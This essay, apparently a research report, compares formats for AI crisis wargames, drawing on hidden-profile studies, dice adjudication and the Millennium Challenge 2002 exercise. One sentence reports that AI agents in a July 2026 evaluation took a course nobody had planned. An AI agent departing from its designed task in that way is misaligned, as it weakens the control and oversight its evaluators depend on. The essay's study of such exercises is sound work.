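Absent roles have a similar effect. In the AI 2027 exercise, Reality plays the rest of the world, including hospitals, power companies and every government without a seat. If a blood shortage came up in Adler's session, the facilitator would have to decide how hospital managers, depots and patients responded, and no player would have the job of challenging those decisions.

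Large military wargames spread this work over a "white cell", a group that only adjudicates. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* also recommends a white cell when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. But full-scale games with many adjudicators can take months or more than a year to plan, and most AI safety groups have only an afternoon and one or two facilitators.

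Some organisers are trying AI instead. Contrary Research has built a game for five teams, set in a world based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI game master reads all the teams' private decisions together and narrates what follows, without dice. The AI Futures Project wants language models to play the other characters in an online version of its exercise, so that millions of people could play without a facilitator. A current model can read forty orders in seconds and can probably draw on more knowledge of blood logistics, software and diplomacy combined than any single facilitator. It would be much less likely to run out of time before detecting the conflict between the repair and telephone orders. But if a single model adjudicated every session, its errors would recur in all of them, much as errors in a booklet of fixed odds do.

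## How does each format use specialists from several fields?

Specialist knowledge can enter an exercise at five points: the written scenario, the briefing, the players, their arguments and the adjudication. The formats rely on different points, so a missing specialist harms each format differently.

In the hospital case, the AI system holds the only current record of blood stocks, and this fact can enter the exercise in several ways. An engineer can tell the scenario writers, who then write the loss of the records into the story. A subject expert can mention it in a briefing. A player who knows it can quietly act on it, for instance by copying the records before anyone touches the system. A player can also raise it as an objection when somebody proposes switching the system off, which lets everyone else use or dispute it. An adjudicator who knows it can rule that depot staff no longer know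 which hospitals to supply first.

| Format | Where it mainly needs specialists | What happens if a domain is missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted exercise | The written scenario | The authors' mistake becomes a fact of the exercise |
| Seminar game | The briefing and the players' discussion | The group leaves a question open, or never thinks of it |
| Matrix game | The reasons for and against each action | The action gets the wrong odds |
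| Free play | The adjudication | A wrong ruling shapes every later turn |

Scriptwriters have weeks to consult an engineer, a logistics manager and a diplomat, and to show each what the others wrote. If they consult no engineer, the script may have every hospital ordering blood by telephone at noon without trouble. An engineer among the players can point out the mistake, but the next inject arrives anyway. Dstl's outcomes booklet can fail in the same way.

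Players in a seminar game share what they know through discussion, so the format works best when they can see the gaps in their knowledge. RAND's groups included nobody from the companies that run power networks, but the players noticed that they didn't know which systems to shut down, and a notetaker recorded the question. They might miss other gaps, since a group with no engineer would have no particular reason to wonder where the stock records are.

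In a matrix game, an action looks too easy when the players miss an objection to it, as with the switch-off order, and too hard when they miss a reason in its favour. They may also leave out a domain that none of them knows, since Dstl found that play drifts towards what the players know.

Of the three formats, free play demands the most from a single person, the adjudicator. OpAnalytics says that an adjudicator who decides everything by discretion has to be highly knowledgeable about all potential outcomes, and probably nobody knows that much about every link in a long harm chain. Intelligence Rising's facilitators followed research on AI, which would be little help in judging what happens at a blood depot. OpAnalytics also warns that even in military games, adjudication may overlook resupply, repairs and replacements. This omission starts to matter when a game covers several days rather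 than one afternoon's fighting.

### How a group can miss what its members know

Inviting the right specialists does not guarantee that the group will use what they know. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member alone holds. The research began with Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), and one of their illustrations fits the hospital case well.

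Suppose an engineer, a logistics manager and a nurse must decide whether to switch off the AI system during the repair. Eleven equally important facts bear on the choice.

| Who knows the facts | Facts for switching off | Facts for leaving on |
|---|---|---|
| All three people | 1 | 4 |
| Only the engineer | 2 | 0 |
| Only the logistics manager | 2 | 0 |
| Only the nurse | 2 | 0 |
| What each person sees | 3 | 4 |
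| What the group could see | 7 | 4 |

Each person sees three facts for switching the system off and four for leaving it on, and so prefers to leave it on. An immediate vote would be unanimous, although the facts together favour switching off by seven to four. Discussion can correct this only if the group hears at least four of the six private facts, because hearing three would leave the count tied at four to four.

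Stasser and Titus give two reasons why that often doesn't happen. The first is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each person has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has an 88% chance of hearing a fact that all three know and a 50% chance of hearing one that only the nurse knows. The chance of hearing at least four of the six private facts is 34%. The second is that people tend to recall and argue for what supports their existing preference. All three arrive preferring to leave the system on, which lowers the chance further.

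In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read all the points, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight good points, though the four members had all eight between them. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate, even though the instructions had warned that other members might have different information. Where the researchers had tilted the descriptions towards one rival, support for that rival rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The seven groups that chose the best candidate all happened to include at least two people who had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

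In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of that time on shared facts, so inviting more specialists does not solve the problem by itself.

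*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more results from the meta-analysis. The extent to which a group pooled its private facts had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, while the extent to which it concentrated its discussion on those facts had a correlation of only 0.25. These correspond to about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. Mentioning each private fact at all therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it. The correlations don't prove this, since a capable group may both share more and decide better. But *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), an experiment with three-person groups, also found that only the amount of private information discussed affected the decision.

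A group may still fail after its members share everything they know. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would, because people judge new facts by how well they fit the preference they already have. In the hospital case, the nurse might hear all about the stock records and decide they can't be very important.

### How far laboratory groups resemble specialists in a crisis

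Most participants in this research were students, but experienced people can also choose poorly. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. They worked in groups of three to choose the best candidate for a management job. Eight other board members, who each received all the information, all chose the same candidate. When the information was divided among the members of a group, only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose that candidate. If most of a group preferred one candidate beforehand, the group chose their favourite 83% of the time. The board members were still fairly confident that they had chosen well.

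Experience in making decisions therefore offers little protection, but crisis exercises differ from these tasks in other ways. Stasser and Titus, like Coffeng and colleagues, gave participants sheets of facts and collected them before the discussion. An engineer who has worked on a software system for years is much less likely to forget how it works, and the other players know that this person is an engineer. Nicholson and colleagues list an experiment in which making it clear who knew what improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Exercises can lose that advantage when they assign roles. If a lawyer plays the hospitals' managers, the badge reads "hospital managers", and the other players may not think to ask the lawyer about the regulator's legal powers.

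Researchers also start every member with a misleading selection of the facts, which must be less common in real life. So the 18% and 19% success rates don't estimate how often a room of specialists would reach the right decision in a crisis.

Other differences make the exercise harder than the laboratory task, where every fact clearly counts for or against someone. In a harm chain, the engineer may not realise that the location of the stock records matters, because that depends on how the depots work. The logistics manager knows how they work but may assume that the records are somewhere else.

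A mix of specialists may also share less information than a group from one field. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies with nearly 4,800 groups and found that teams of similar people shared somewhat more information than teams of dissimilar ones. The preference for discussing facts that members already had in common was stronger in tasks with no demonstrably right answer. Most decisions in an AI crisis are of this kind, although only four studies covered such tasks.

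Whether participants know each other also matters. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when some clues were private, groups that included people who knew each other did better. An afternoon exercise for strangers from several professions combines most of these disadvantages. Wanting to choose well may not overcome them. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option, and their groups still did worse than guessing.

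### Does a round of objections help?

A seminar game is fairly similar to the open discussion in these experiments. There is reason to expect a matrix game's round of objections to bring out more private facts. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, groups are more likely to mention and repeat shared arguments than private ones. In a matrix game, players gain nothing by repeating an argument, and they have an incentive to raise objections because an accepted objection changes the odds.

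The order of the steps may also help. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which some groups had to exchange facts about the options before stating their preferences. Of these groups, 40% found the best option, compared with 7% of the groups that began with their preferences. In a matrix game with probability cards, everyone also hears the reasons before giving an estimate, although the player who proposes the action has already shown a preference.

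The closest experiments on requiring people to argue a position are less encouraging. In *Information sampling and group decision making* (Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), each member of a three-person group had to argue for one candidate and against the other two. These groups discussed more facts, both shared and private, than groups without the procedure, but Nicholson and colleagues report that their decisions were no better. Coffeng and colleagues gave half of their groups either a similar procedure or a sheet for listing pros and cons. Three of those 21 groups chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups given neither. That difference could be due to chance. But the groups given a procedure felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, which is worrying in an exercise whose participants will go on to handle real crises.

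Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against what the group favours, made better decisions but had more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues point out that the result came from 25 groups, too few for a firm conclusion. Waddell and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink when the best answer is harder to find.

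None of these experiments used a matrix game, so any comparison with a seminar game is an inference. A required round of objections probably brings out more private facts than open discussion. It is less certain to improve the rulings, because the facilitator still has to recognise which facts are decisive.

The round also rewards players only for facts that help their own side. The engineer who plays the AI supplier wants the system to stay on, and will gladly mention the stock records. But suppose only the engineer knows that staff could print those records in ten minutes, which would weaken the case for keeping the system on. The rules give the engineer no reason to mention this. In a seminar game where all the players advise the same president, the engineer would have less to lose by mentioning it.

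### Checking a claim that only one person understands

Suppose the engineer says the repair will take four hours, and nobody else in the room understands software. Hidden-profile experiments offer no guidance on whether the group should believe this, because the researchers make sure that every private fact is true. A laboratory group can therefore misjudge such a fact only by ignoring it or giving it too little weight. In an exercise, the group can also make the mistake of trusting a specialist who is out of date, overconfident or playing a company that benefits if the repair sounds quick.

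Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch cite the psychologist Laughlin's conditions for a group to accept a correct answer that only some members have. The group needs enough information, and the other members must be able to recognise the correct answer. Those who have it need the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The lone engineer in a matrix game may well have the ability, but the other players can't recognise a sound estimate of a software repair, the role gives the engineer the wrong motivation, and the argument lasts only five minutes.

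People outside a field can still ask questions that help them judge a specialist's claim. The logistics manager can ask how long the last two repairs took. The nurse can ask what hospital staff would see on their screens after two hours if the repair was going well, so the group knows what to look for in the next turn. Anyone can ask for a range instead of a single figure, or ask what another engineer might dispute. The facilitator can also ask what the group would do if the repair took four days, and have the notetaker mark the estimate as unchecked so that a second engineer can review it later. These checks are based on common sense, not experiments, and a fluent specialist could pass all of them and still be wrong.

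The harm an expert's unchecked claim can do depends on the format. Script writers can ask a second engineer to check the claim before anyone plays. In a seminar game, it can sway all of the group's advice. A matrix game limits its effect because it counts as only one reason among several, but that is a disadvantage when the claim is true and decisive. In free play, the only expert may be the adjudicator. The players then hear only the result, such as that the system came back after four hours, and may not realise that it rests on an assumption.

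### Remedies

Asking for written judgements before the discussion would protect junior people from the influence of senior ones. But if each person has only part of the evidence, combining their judgements can give the wrong answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different third piece that points to innocence. Each votes guilty because they have more evidence of guilt than of innocence, although the full evidence favours innocence by three pieces to two. Probability cards have the same weakness if players reveal them before hearing the relevant objections.

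Participants would therefore do better to write down facts instead of verdicts. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a research review, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. But Stasser and Titus had everyone list what they remembered before the discussion, and most groups with divided information still chose badly, so private lists are probably not enough. The facilitator could collect the lists and read out every fact that appears on only one of them, which would also help people who are slow to speak in a second language. This step is an inference from the research, but it would take little effort to try.

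Naming an objector for each domain makes it clear who knows what, which has experimental support. It also tells people to disagree, and the trials of advocates give mixed evidence for that. Genuine disagreement has a better record. Nicholson and colleagues list an experiment in which a dissenting minority improved both the exchange of information and the decision. The objector for logistics should therefore be somebody who runs depots, and should be allowed to stay silent when there is nothing to object to. Drawing up the list of objectors also lets the organisers find out before play if nobody can speak for a domain such as diplomacy.

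Nicholson and colleagues tested a gentler way of finding faults. They asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider what they would change. In a hiring task, this improved both information sharing and the decision. The method resembles RAND's backcast, but it applies to the group's own decision instead of the origins of the crisis. A seminar game could add this step to each turn in about ten minutes, without requiring any one person to act as the critic.

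A panel of specialist adjudicators would reduce how much any one person has to know, though the argument for it is mostly an inference. The same research suggests a danger, because an engineer, a logistics manager and a diplomat on a panel would each know facts that the others don't. If each member rules only on their own domain, nobody may notice a conflict like the one between the repair and the telephone orders. The panel would have to work through the chain together, with each member stating what they assume about the step before theirs. This would add to the wait between turns, and Turnitsa already describes free adjudication as very demanding of referees' time and labour.

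Replacing the panel with several AI models might not avoid the problem. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks after groups of language models had consistently failed at an initial set. In each task, the models share some information and each also receives a private clue. According to *Consilience* (2026), such groups reproduce many of the failures that psychologists found in people. A single model that reads every team's orders does not have to combine information divided among several models, but it would still lack any fact that no participant had typed in, such as where one health service keeps its stock records.

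Experts on call are cheaper than a panel, because one engineer could serve several exercises by telephone. They can settle a factual question, and they can confirm or dispute what a lone specialist has said. But they answer only when somebody asks, and a facilitator who has never wondered about the stock records won't call. A standing instruction could help, such as having the facilitator call the engineer before ruling on any order that changes the software. If the answer arrives after the ruling, the facilitator can go back and replay from that point, but OpAnalytics warns that players find it hard to forget what happened the first time and that few timetables allow for a replay.

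Rotating who speaks first would stop the same senior person from opening every discussion. Indirect evidence supports this, because people who learn what others prefer are less likely to find the best answer. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know anyone else's preference, compared with 28% when they did know. Rotation still lets whoever speaks first influence the others, so the first speaker should offer facts and leave preferences until later. For a harm chain, a fixed order may work better than rotation. The engineer would speak first, then the logistics manager and then the diplomat, because each needs the answers that come before.

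## Which format lets players find routes the designers did not write?

The classic argument for playing a crisis against other people comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a blog post, quotes his 1987 essay on war games. His "impossibility theorem" holds that people, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, another player can do something you never considered, and you have to respond. Schelling accepted that games also hold people's attention and let officials try out policies that they wouldn't yet want to be responsible for proposing. But analysts could in principle reach the same insights without a game, so he rested his case on the theorem.

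The argument shows only that designers need other people's ideas, and they could get some of those by sending the scenario to ten specialists and asking what is missing. A game also shows how players respond to an unexpected move, and those responses can themselves be unexpected. The theorem applies to everyone in the room, including the adjudicator, so the group can still miss ideas that would not occur to any of its members.

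Players sometimes surprise designers by avoiding an expected escalation. In an interview with WGBH, an American public broadcaster, a participant in early Cold War crisis games recalls that the first was meant to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. The organisers expected a war in Europe to turn nuclear very quickly, but after many games hardly anything had happened at the headquarters. They would not have learned that players avoided escalation if the exercise had been scripted, because the script would have guaranteed it.

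Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that during an evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took a course nobody had planned. Designers of AI exercises therefore have good reason to expect gaps in their own scenarios.

For players to use a route the designers did not write, a player has to think of it, the rules have to allow it, and the adjudicator has to accept it and let it change what happens next. Players can follow a new route furthest in free play, while in a matrix game the adjudicator can accept one within minutes. In a seminar game, a new route may be recorded but never followed, especially if the organisers have already written the next turn. This ranking is based on the rules of each format, not on a count of the routes that players found.

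### One route in four formats

Suppose the designers of the hospital exercise expect the shortage to end with an accusation of sabotage and the recall of an ambassador. During play, a nurse suggests moving patients who need surgery to the few hospitals that never adopted the AI system. Those hospitals soon fill up, and the nearest spare beds are across the border, in the state that some ministers want to accuse. That state agrees to take 300 patients, which gives ministers a strong reason not to accuse it, so the diplomatic crisis may never start.

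| Format | Does anyone think of it? | Do the rules allow it? | Does it change events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted exercise | Players mostly look for the expected response | Only as a reply to an inject | No, the ambassador leaves at two o'clock anyway |
| Seminar game with prewritten turns | Open discussion helps, but prepared options may narrow it | Yes, as advice | No, it goes into the notes and the next briefing ignores it |
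| Matrix game | Each player has to propose something every turn | Yes, one action at a time | Yes, within minutes, if the roll succeeds |
| Free play | Teams plan privately and react to each other | Yes, within a player's role and any limit on actions | Yes, as far as the adjudicator can work out the effects |

People search harder for an unexpected route when they have a reason to want one. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, everyone advises the same president, so no player gains by finding a flaw in the plan, as an opposing team would in a matrix game or free play. In a matrix game, however, the nurse may not mention the border hospitals because the idea is only half worked out. In free play, the nurse's team could discuss it privately first.

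Rules can prevent players from taking a route that one of them has already thought of. CONTESTED's list of actions might not include sending patients abroad. Intelligence Rising would allow the request, but it would use one of the team's two policy actions per turn, and the team may have something more urgent to do.

The formats differ most in what happens after a player proposes the route. RAND's notetaker would write down the border hospitals, and an analyst might later recommend an agreement on sharing beds. But the second turn would still open with the ambassador's recall, so the players would never learn whether the agreement could have prevented it. A facilitator who wrote the next briefing during a coffee break could build the idea into it.

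In a matrix game, once the roll to transfer 300 patients to the foreign state's hospitals succeeds, a minister who still wants to accuse that state has to explain why the cabinet would do so while the patients are there.

Free play can take the route through many more consequences. Turnitsa credits free adjudication with letting referees rule on situations that no set of rules predicted. Turnitsa also doubts that any rule system could judge whether a player has found a plausible way to defeat an opponent, and leaves that judgement to people. AI game masters, which have appeared since that 2016 article, can at least attempt it. But whoever adjudicates the border route has to know which patients can travel safely, whether foreign hospitals can read their records, and how voters would react. Adjudicators who don't know may announce that talks are continuing, which sounds neutral but stops the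 route without anyone having rejected it.

### How dice bury a long route

A matrix game would break the border route into at least five arguments:

1. Hospitals select patients who can travel.
2. The hospitals without the AI system admit as many as they can.
3. Ambulances carry the rest across the border.
4. Families accept treatment abroad.
5. The cabinet drops the accusation.

If the reasons for and against each step are balanced, each step needs a roll of 7 or higher and has a 58% chance of success. The first three steps all succeed about 20% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58), and all five about 7%. Even if players attempted the whole route in each of four runs, it would have only a 24% chance of working at least once.

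Those figures are correct if the five steps are independent and each has a 58% chance. In that case the plan is unlikely to succeed, and a minister ought to know it. But 58% is usually the chance the rules give when neither side has the better argument, and nobody has estimated the step's actual chance. Success at one step also tends to make later steps more likely to succeed. Once the hospitals have safely sent 50 patients abroad, sending the next 250 should be easier.

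Role-playing games have the same problem. *The Art of Rulings*, from The Alexandrian, a blog for people who run such games, calls it "rolling to failure". A character with a 75% chance of sneaking past each guard has a 42% chance of passing three and less than a 25% chance of passing five. The blog recommends letting one roll stand until the character changes approach. On the border route, one roll could cover selecting and moving the patients, because the same people carry out both as part of the same plan. Persuading families and persuading the cabinet are different tasks, so each would need its own roll.

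The table compares some other changes, all with a target of 7 at the start.

| Rule | Chance of completing three steps | Chance of completing five steps |
|---|---|---|
| One roll per step, and a failure ends the route | 20% | 7% |
| Success at one step counts as an extra reason for the next | 30% | 16% |
| A roll of 5 or 6 is a partial success, and the route continues | 58% | 40% |
| The player may retry failed steps, with six turns in all | 80% | 21% |

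Allowing partial success is the best way to keep long routes from ending early. On a 5 or 6, the patients might arrive two days late, or the foreign government might ask for something in return. The route continues with a new problem for the players to solve, which is often more informative than a clean success or a dead end. *The 4 Box Approach* (Mouat, 2013) describes a method that assigns percentages to several possible outcomes, including an "unfortunate success" and a "disaster". Before rolling, the player looks at those percentages and may try to improve them by adding resources or waiting for a better moment. Mouat considers this discussion possibly the most important step. It gives the ministry a chance to find more ambulances before the roll.

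Retries help a three-step route a great deal but a five-step route much less, because a player with six turns can fail only once and still complete five steps. Each retry also takes a turn the player could have used for something else. With no limit on retries, almost any plan would eventually work, so the facilitator should ask what the player has changed before allowing another roll.

The group can also judge the whole chain at once. Everyone hears the full plan, raises objections to any part of it, and agrees on a single figure for one roll. This is quick and lets people consider how the steps support each other. But nobody can interfere halfway through, and a well-told plan can seem more likely than it is. To keep the group from overestimating the plan, the facilitator can ask about the weakest step first. If the group thinks the cabinet has only a 30% chance of dropping the accusation,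 the whole plan can't have a better chance than that.

Free play without dice tends to have the opposite fault. An adjudicator who thinks that each of the five steps will probably work may rule that they all do, so a plan with a 7% chance of success succeeds every time. This error is serious if the sponsor wants to know whether the plan would work, but it matters less if the sponsor wants to see where the route leads, because the players reach the end of it.

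### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the American armed forces held an exercise in which one player's unexpected attack succeeded in the simulation and the organisers then reversed most of it. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the event as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever run. It involved more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations and combined live forces with computer simulation. It was meant to test a set of new ideas about winning wars quickly, known as Rapid Decisive Operations. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* gives its cost as $250 million.

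The scenario was set in 2007, in a Middle Eastern country where a rogue general controlled much of the territory. Paul Van Riper, a retired US Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. *World Naval Developments* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) identifies the country as Iran but notes that the opposing regime apparently behaved more like Iraq's. According to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, called the exercise free play just before it began and said that the opposing force had the ability to win.

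In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) explains why he attacked first. The American side had issued demands with a deadline, ignored two attempts to open talks, and moved more ships into the Gulf, so Van Riper's character concluded that war was coming anyway. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and airfields signalled to aircraft with lights instead of radio, so the Americans had little to intercept. Missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft then overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Jones reports that the attack destroyed nineteen simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

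A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships assessed the damage. The organisers then discovered that a flaw in the linked simulations had prevented the American ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by such missiles, which saved only one cruiser. The control group nevertheless ruled that the attack had destroyed just four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships the American side needed to continue. Jones found that the official report called the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful".

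Van Riper had faced some restrictions from the start, including limits on attacking at night, and others followed:

- The control group refused two requests to have terrorists shoot down American military flights. For one of them, it explained that the computer tracking the American deployment had too little spare memory to stop or change the run.
- It refused to let him use chemical weapons, first because this didn't suit the general's character and later because the American response would have involved information too secret for the exercise.
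- From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The staff had to leave air-defence radars switched on and absorb the American strikes on them.
- On 5 August, the staff had to script a surrender on two of four islands, because the American side could not gather enough forces to attack all four.

Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that the result had been "preordained" from at least 31 July.

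Routes outside ordinary combat had even less support. Van Riper wanted to keep the Americans guessing about whether the rogue general was secretly working with his own government, but the control group held him back during the first two days because it had too few civilian officials to respond. The simulation also did not model American or neutral infrastructure, so staff had to work out any attack on it by hand and in less detail. The same could easily happen in an AI exercise. If nobody is available to rule on public trust or hospital supplies, the organisers may steer players away from those domains without deciding to exclude them.

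The organisers had substantial reasons for what they did. At a Pentagon briefing that September (Kernan and Cash, 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*), Kernan explained that transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the training areas for that. Kernan also blamed the simulation for the fleet's losses. Real ships in the live exercise had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts there too, although the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' self-defence models because they kept firing on simulated civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the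 outcome in advance, but regretted having used the words "free play".

These are good reasons to doubt that a real attack would have sunk nineteen ships, and removing the hits by air-launched missiles does not address them. The organisers did learn from the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's concepts, told reporters that it had exposed a failure in the new intelligence method, because the American staff did not see the attack coming even though their commander sensed it. Van Riper points out that an American intelligence summary from 15 July had mentioned training for near-simultaneous missile strikes. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment rigged to approve them all.

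Van Riper's main complaint is still convincing. After 29 July, the American side no longer faced an opponent who could choose how to respond, so its later victories are weak evidence that the new concepts would work against one. The organisers gave two kinds of reason for the reset. Jones reports an adjudicator's view that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare, while Van Riper's account of the minimum number of ships suggests that the timetable mattered more. A facilitator who rules out a route should tell players whether it is implausible or doesn't fit the timetable. Specialists can discuss why a route is implausible, and one that doesn't fit the timetable may deserve another session.

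The organisers could perhaps have done both, with a few people following the loss of the fleet in simulation while the live landings went ahead as planned. Kernan said at the briefing that he preferred simulation for this kind of work because staff can stop, go back and try again without wasting the troops' time. Splitting the play this way is far easier in an AI exercise, because no transport aircraft are waiting on a runway. If a player's route would use up the rest of the afternoon, the facilitator can photograph the map, return to the planned story, and invite a smaller group back to play out the alternative.

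A discovery also has to reach the people who could use it. Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Van Riper told Jones that some of the lessons "were never shared".

### Do free games keep finding the same things?

A dozen storylines kept recurring across 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which is not what we would expect if free play is good at producing new routes. The storylines may reflect real pressures, such as the temptation to race, that any sensible group will run into. Or the games may have had too much in common, since they shared a senior team of three facilitators and the designers' assumptions about AI research. A facilitator who has watched ten agreements collapse may well adjudicate the eleventh in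 the same way. The games were therefore not independent searches for new routes, and the last ten probably added less than the first ten.

The storylines are also very broad. "An international agreement comes under strain" could describe a stolen AI model in one game and a disputed inspection in another. A list of storylines omits this difference, which would matter to a government trying to prevent either. The recurrence is therefore evidence that free play tends to return to the same themes, but weaker evidence that it repeats the same routes.

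Changing the facilitator, the roles or the opening situation would probably produce more variety than repeating the same game. In Adler's session, an unplanned second AI player added variety.

Implausible ideas are a different problem. Schelling valued the freedom to try policies without being responsible for them, but players with that freedom may also do things nobody in the real job would risk. The attempted coup by "The Public" in The Endgame, for instance, may reflect boredom more than public opinion. Players can also exploit the exercise itself. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when the live forces would have to act, which a real enemy might not have known. Van Riper, however, wrote that he had no access to the American side's information.

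An implausible idea does little harm in a seminar game because it takes up only a few minutes. In a matrix game, the other players can object to it immediately. It can do more harm in free play. If hospital managers seize the supplier's offices on the second evening and the adjudicator lets them, the group may spend the rest of the day on a crisis that could never have happened.

Stricter adjudication would prevent some of this, but it would also reject some real discoveries, which tend to look odd at first. The navy objected to its losses in Millennium Challenge, saying it never fights that way. That is a fair criticism of where the simulation put its ships, but it doesn't prove that an enemy could never catch them close to shore. An adjudicator who refuses an action should be able to name the physical, legal or practical obstacle that stops it, such as the police guarding the supplier's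 offices. If the only objection is that nobody has done it before, the adjudicator should give the action a low chance of success instead of refusing it.

### A sealed list of expected routes

Designers can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had expected an idea all along, or that an ordinary one was a revelation. A sealed list would prevent both. It could work as follows:

1. Before play, the designers write down every route they can think of. Each entry states where the route starts, which domains it passes through and how it ends. They give the list to someone outside the team, who keeps it sealed.
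2. During play, a notetaker records every route that players propose and where it stops. The rules may forbid it, a roll may fail, the adjudicator may reject it, or time may run out.
3. Afterwards, two people who did not design the exercise compare the notes with the list and set aside every route that is not on it.
4. Outside specialists rate those routes for plausibility and importance, without knowing which format produced them.

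The entries in the designers' list of routes have to be specific. An entry such as "public trust falls" would match almost anything that upsets the public, so the players would seem to have discovered nothing. If the list has only three routes, nearly everything the players find will look new. Using the same scenario and list for every format would at least make the comparison fair, even if the list is poor.

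Players can discover more than new actions. Turnitsa reproduces a longer list, which includes new ways of thinking about a problem, information that decisions turn out to need, and previously unknown relationships between parts of the problem. The border route contains one such relationship, between spare hospital beds and a diplomatic accusation, so it should count as a discovery even if the designers had listed patient transfers and the accusation separately.

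The specialists' judgement also needs checking, so the organisers could mix a few routes from the sealed list, and a few deliberately absurd ones, in with the players' ideas. A specialist who rates the absurd routes highly is too generous, and one who rejects everything unfamiliar may be dismissing the ideas the exercise was meant to find. Where specialists disagree about a route, the organisers should report the disagreement, because an average would make that route look the same as one they all consider mediocre.

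The result should be several numbers, not a single score. Suppose a seminar game produces twelve new routes. Specialists find six of them plausible, but none affects later events. A free-play session of the same length produces fifteen, of which specialists find four plausible, and the players follow three of those four through several turns. The seminar game would suit a sponsor who wants a wide range of ideas to study later, while free play would suit one who wants to know what a new route leads to.

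The same list could test Schelling's argument. The organisers would give the scenario to an equal number of similar people, who would each write down routes alone for as long as the game lasts. If they found as many plausible new routes as the players did, the benefit would come from asking more people, and a questionnaire would be cheaper. Schelling's case for games would be stronger if the players found routes that nobody working alone had written down, particularly routes that began as a response to another player's move.

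## Can results be trusted and compared between runs?

A single run of a game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose a free-play session of the hospital case ends with the foreign state treating 300 patients and the ministers dropping their accusation. The organisers learn that events could end this way, at least in the judgement of the people in the room, but they still don't know whether that would happen one time in three or one time in fifty. Similarly, if the engineer and the diplomat argue for twenty minutes about whether to admit the fault, the sponsor learns that informed people can disagree, but not how many would take each side.

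More runs help, but four are still very few. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times and gave weight to concerns that all four groups raised. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular concern, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four did. With thirty such concerns, about two would come up in every run by luck. Even a hundred runs would show only how often players do something in that game. The organisers could treat this as a forecast only if they had good reason to think that the players, rulings and scenario resemble a real crisis.

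Wargamers discuss these problems in terms of repeatability and validity. A game is repeatable if another run under the same conditions gives much the same result, and valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. A game with fixed odds, such as Dstl's CONTESTED, can therefore be repeatable without being valid. A game can also be valid for one purpose but not for another.

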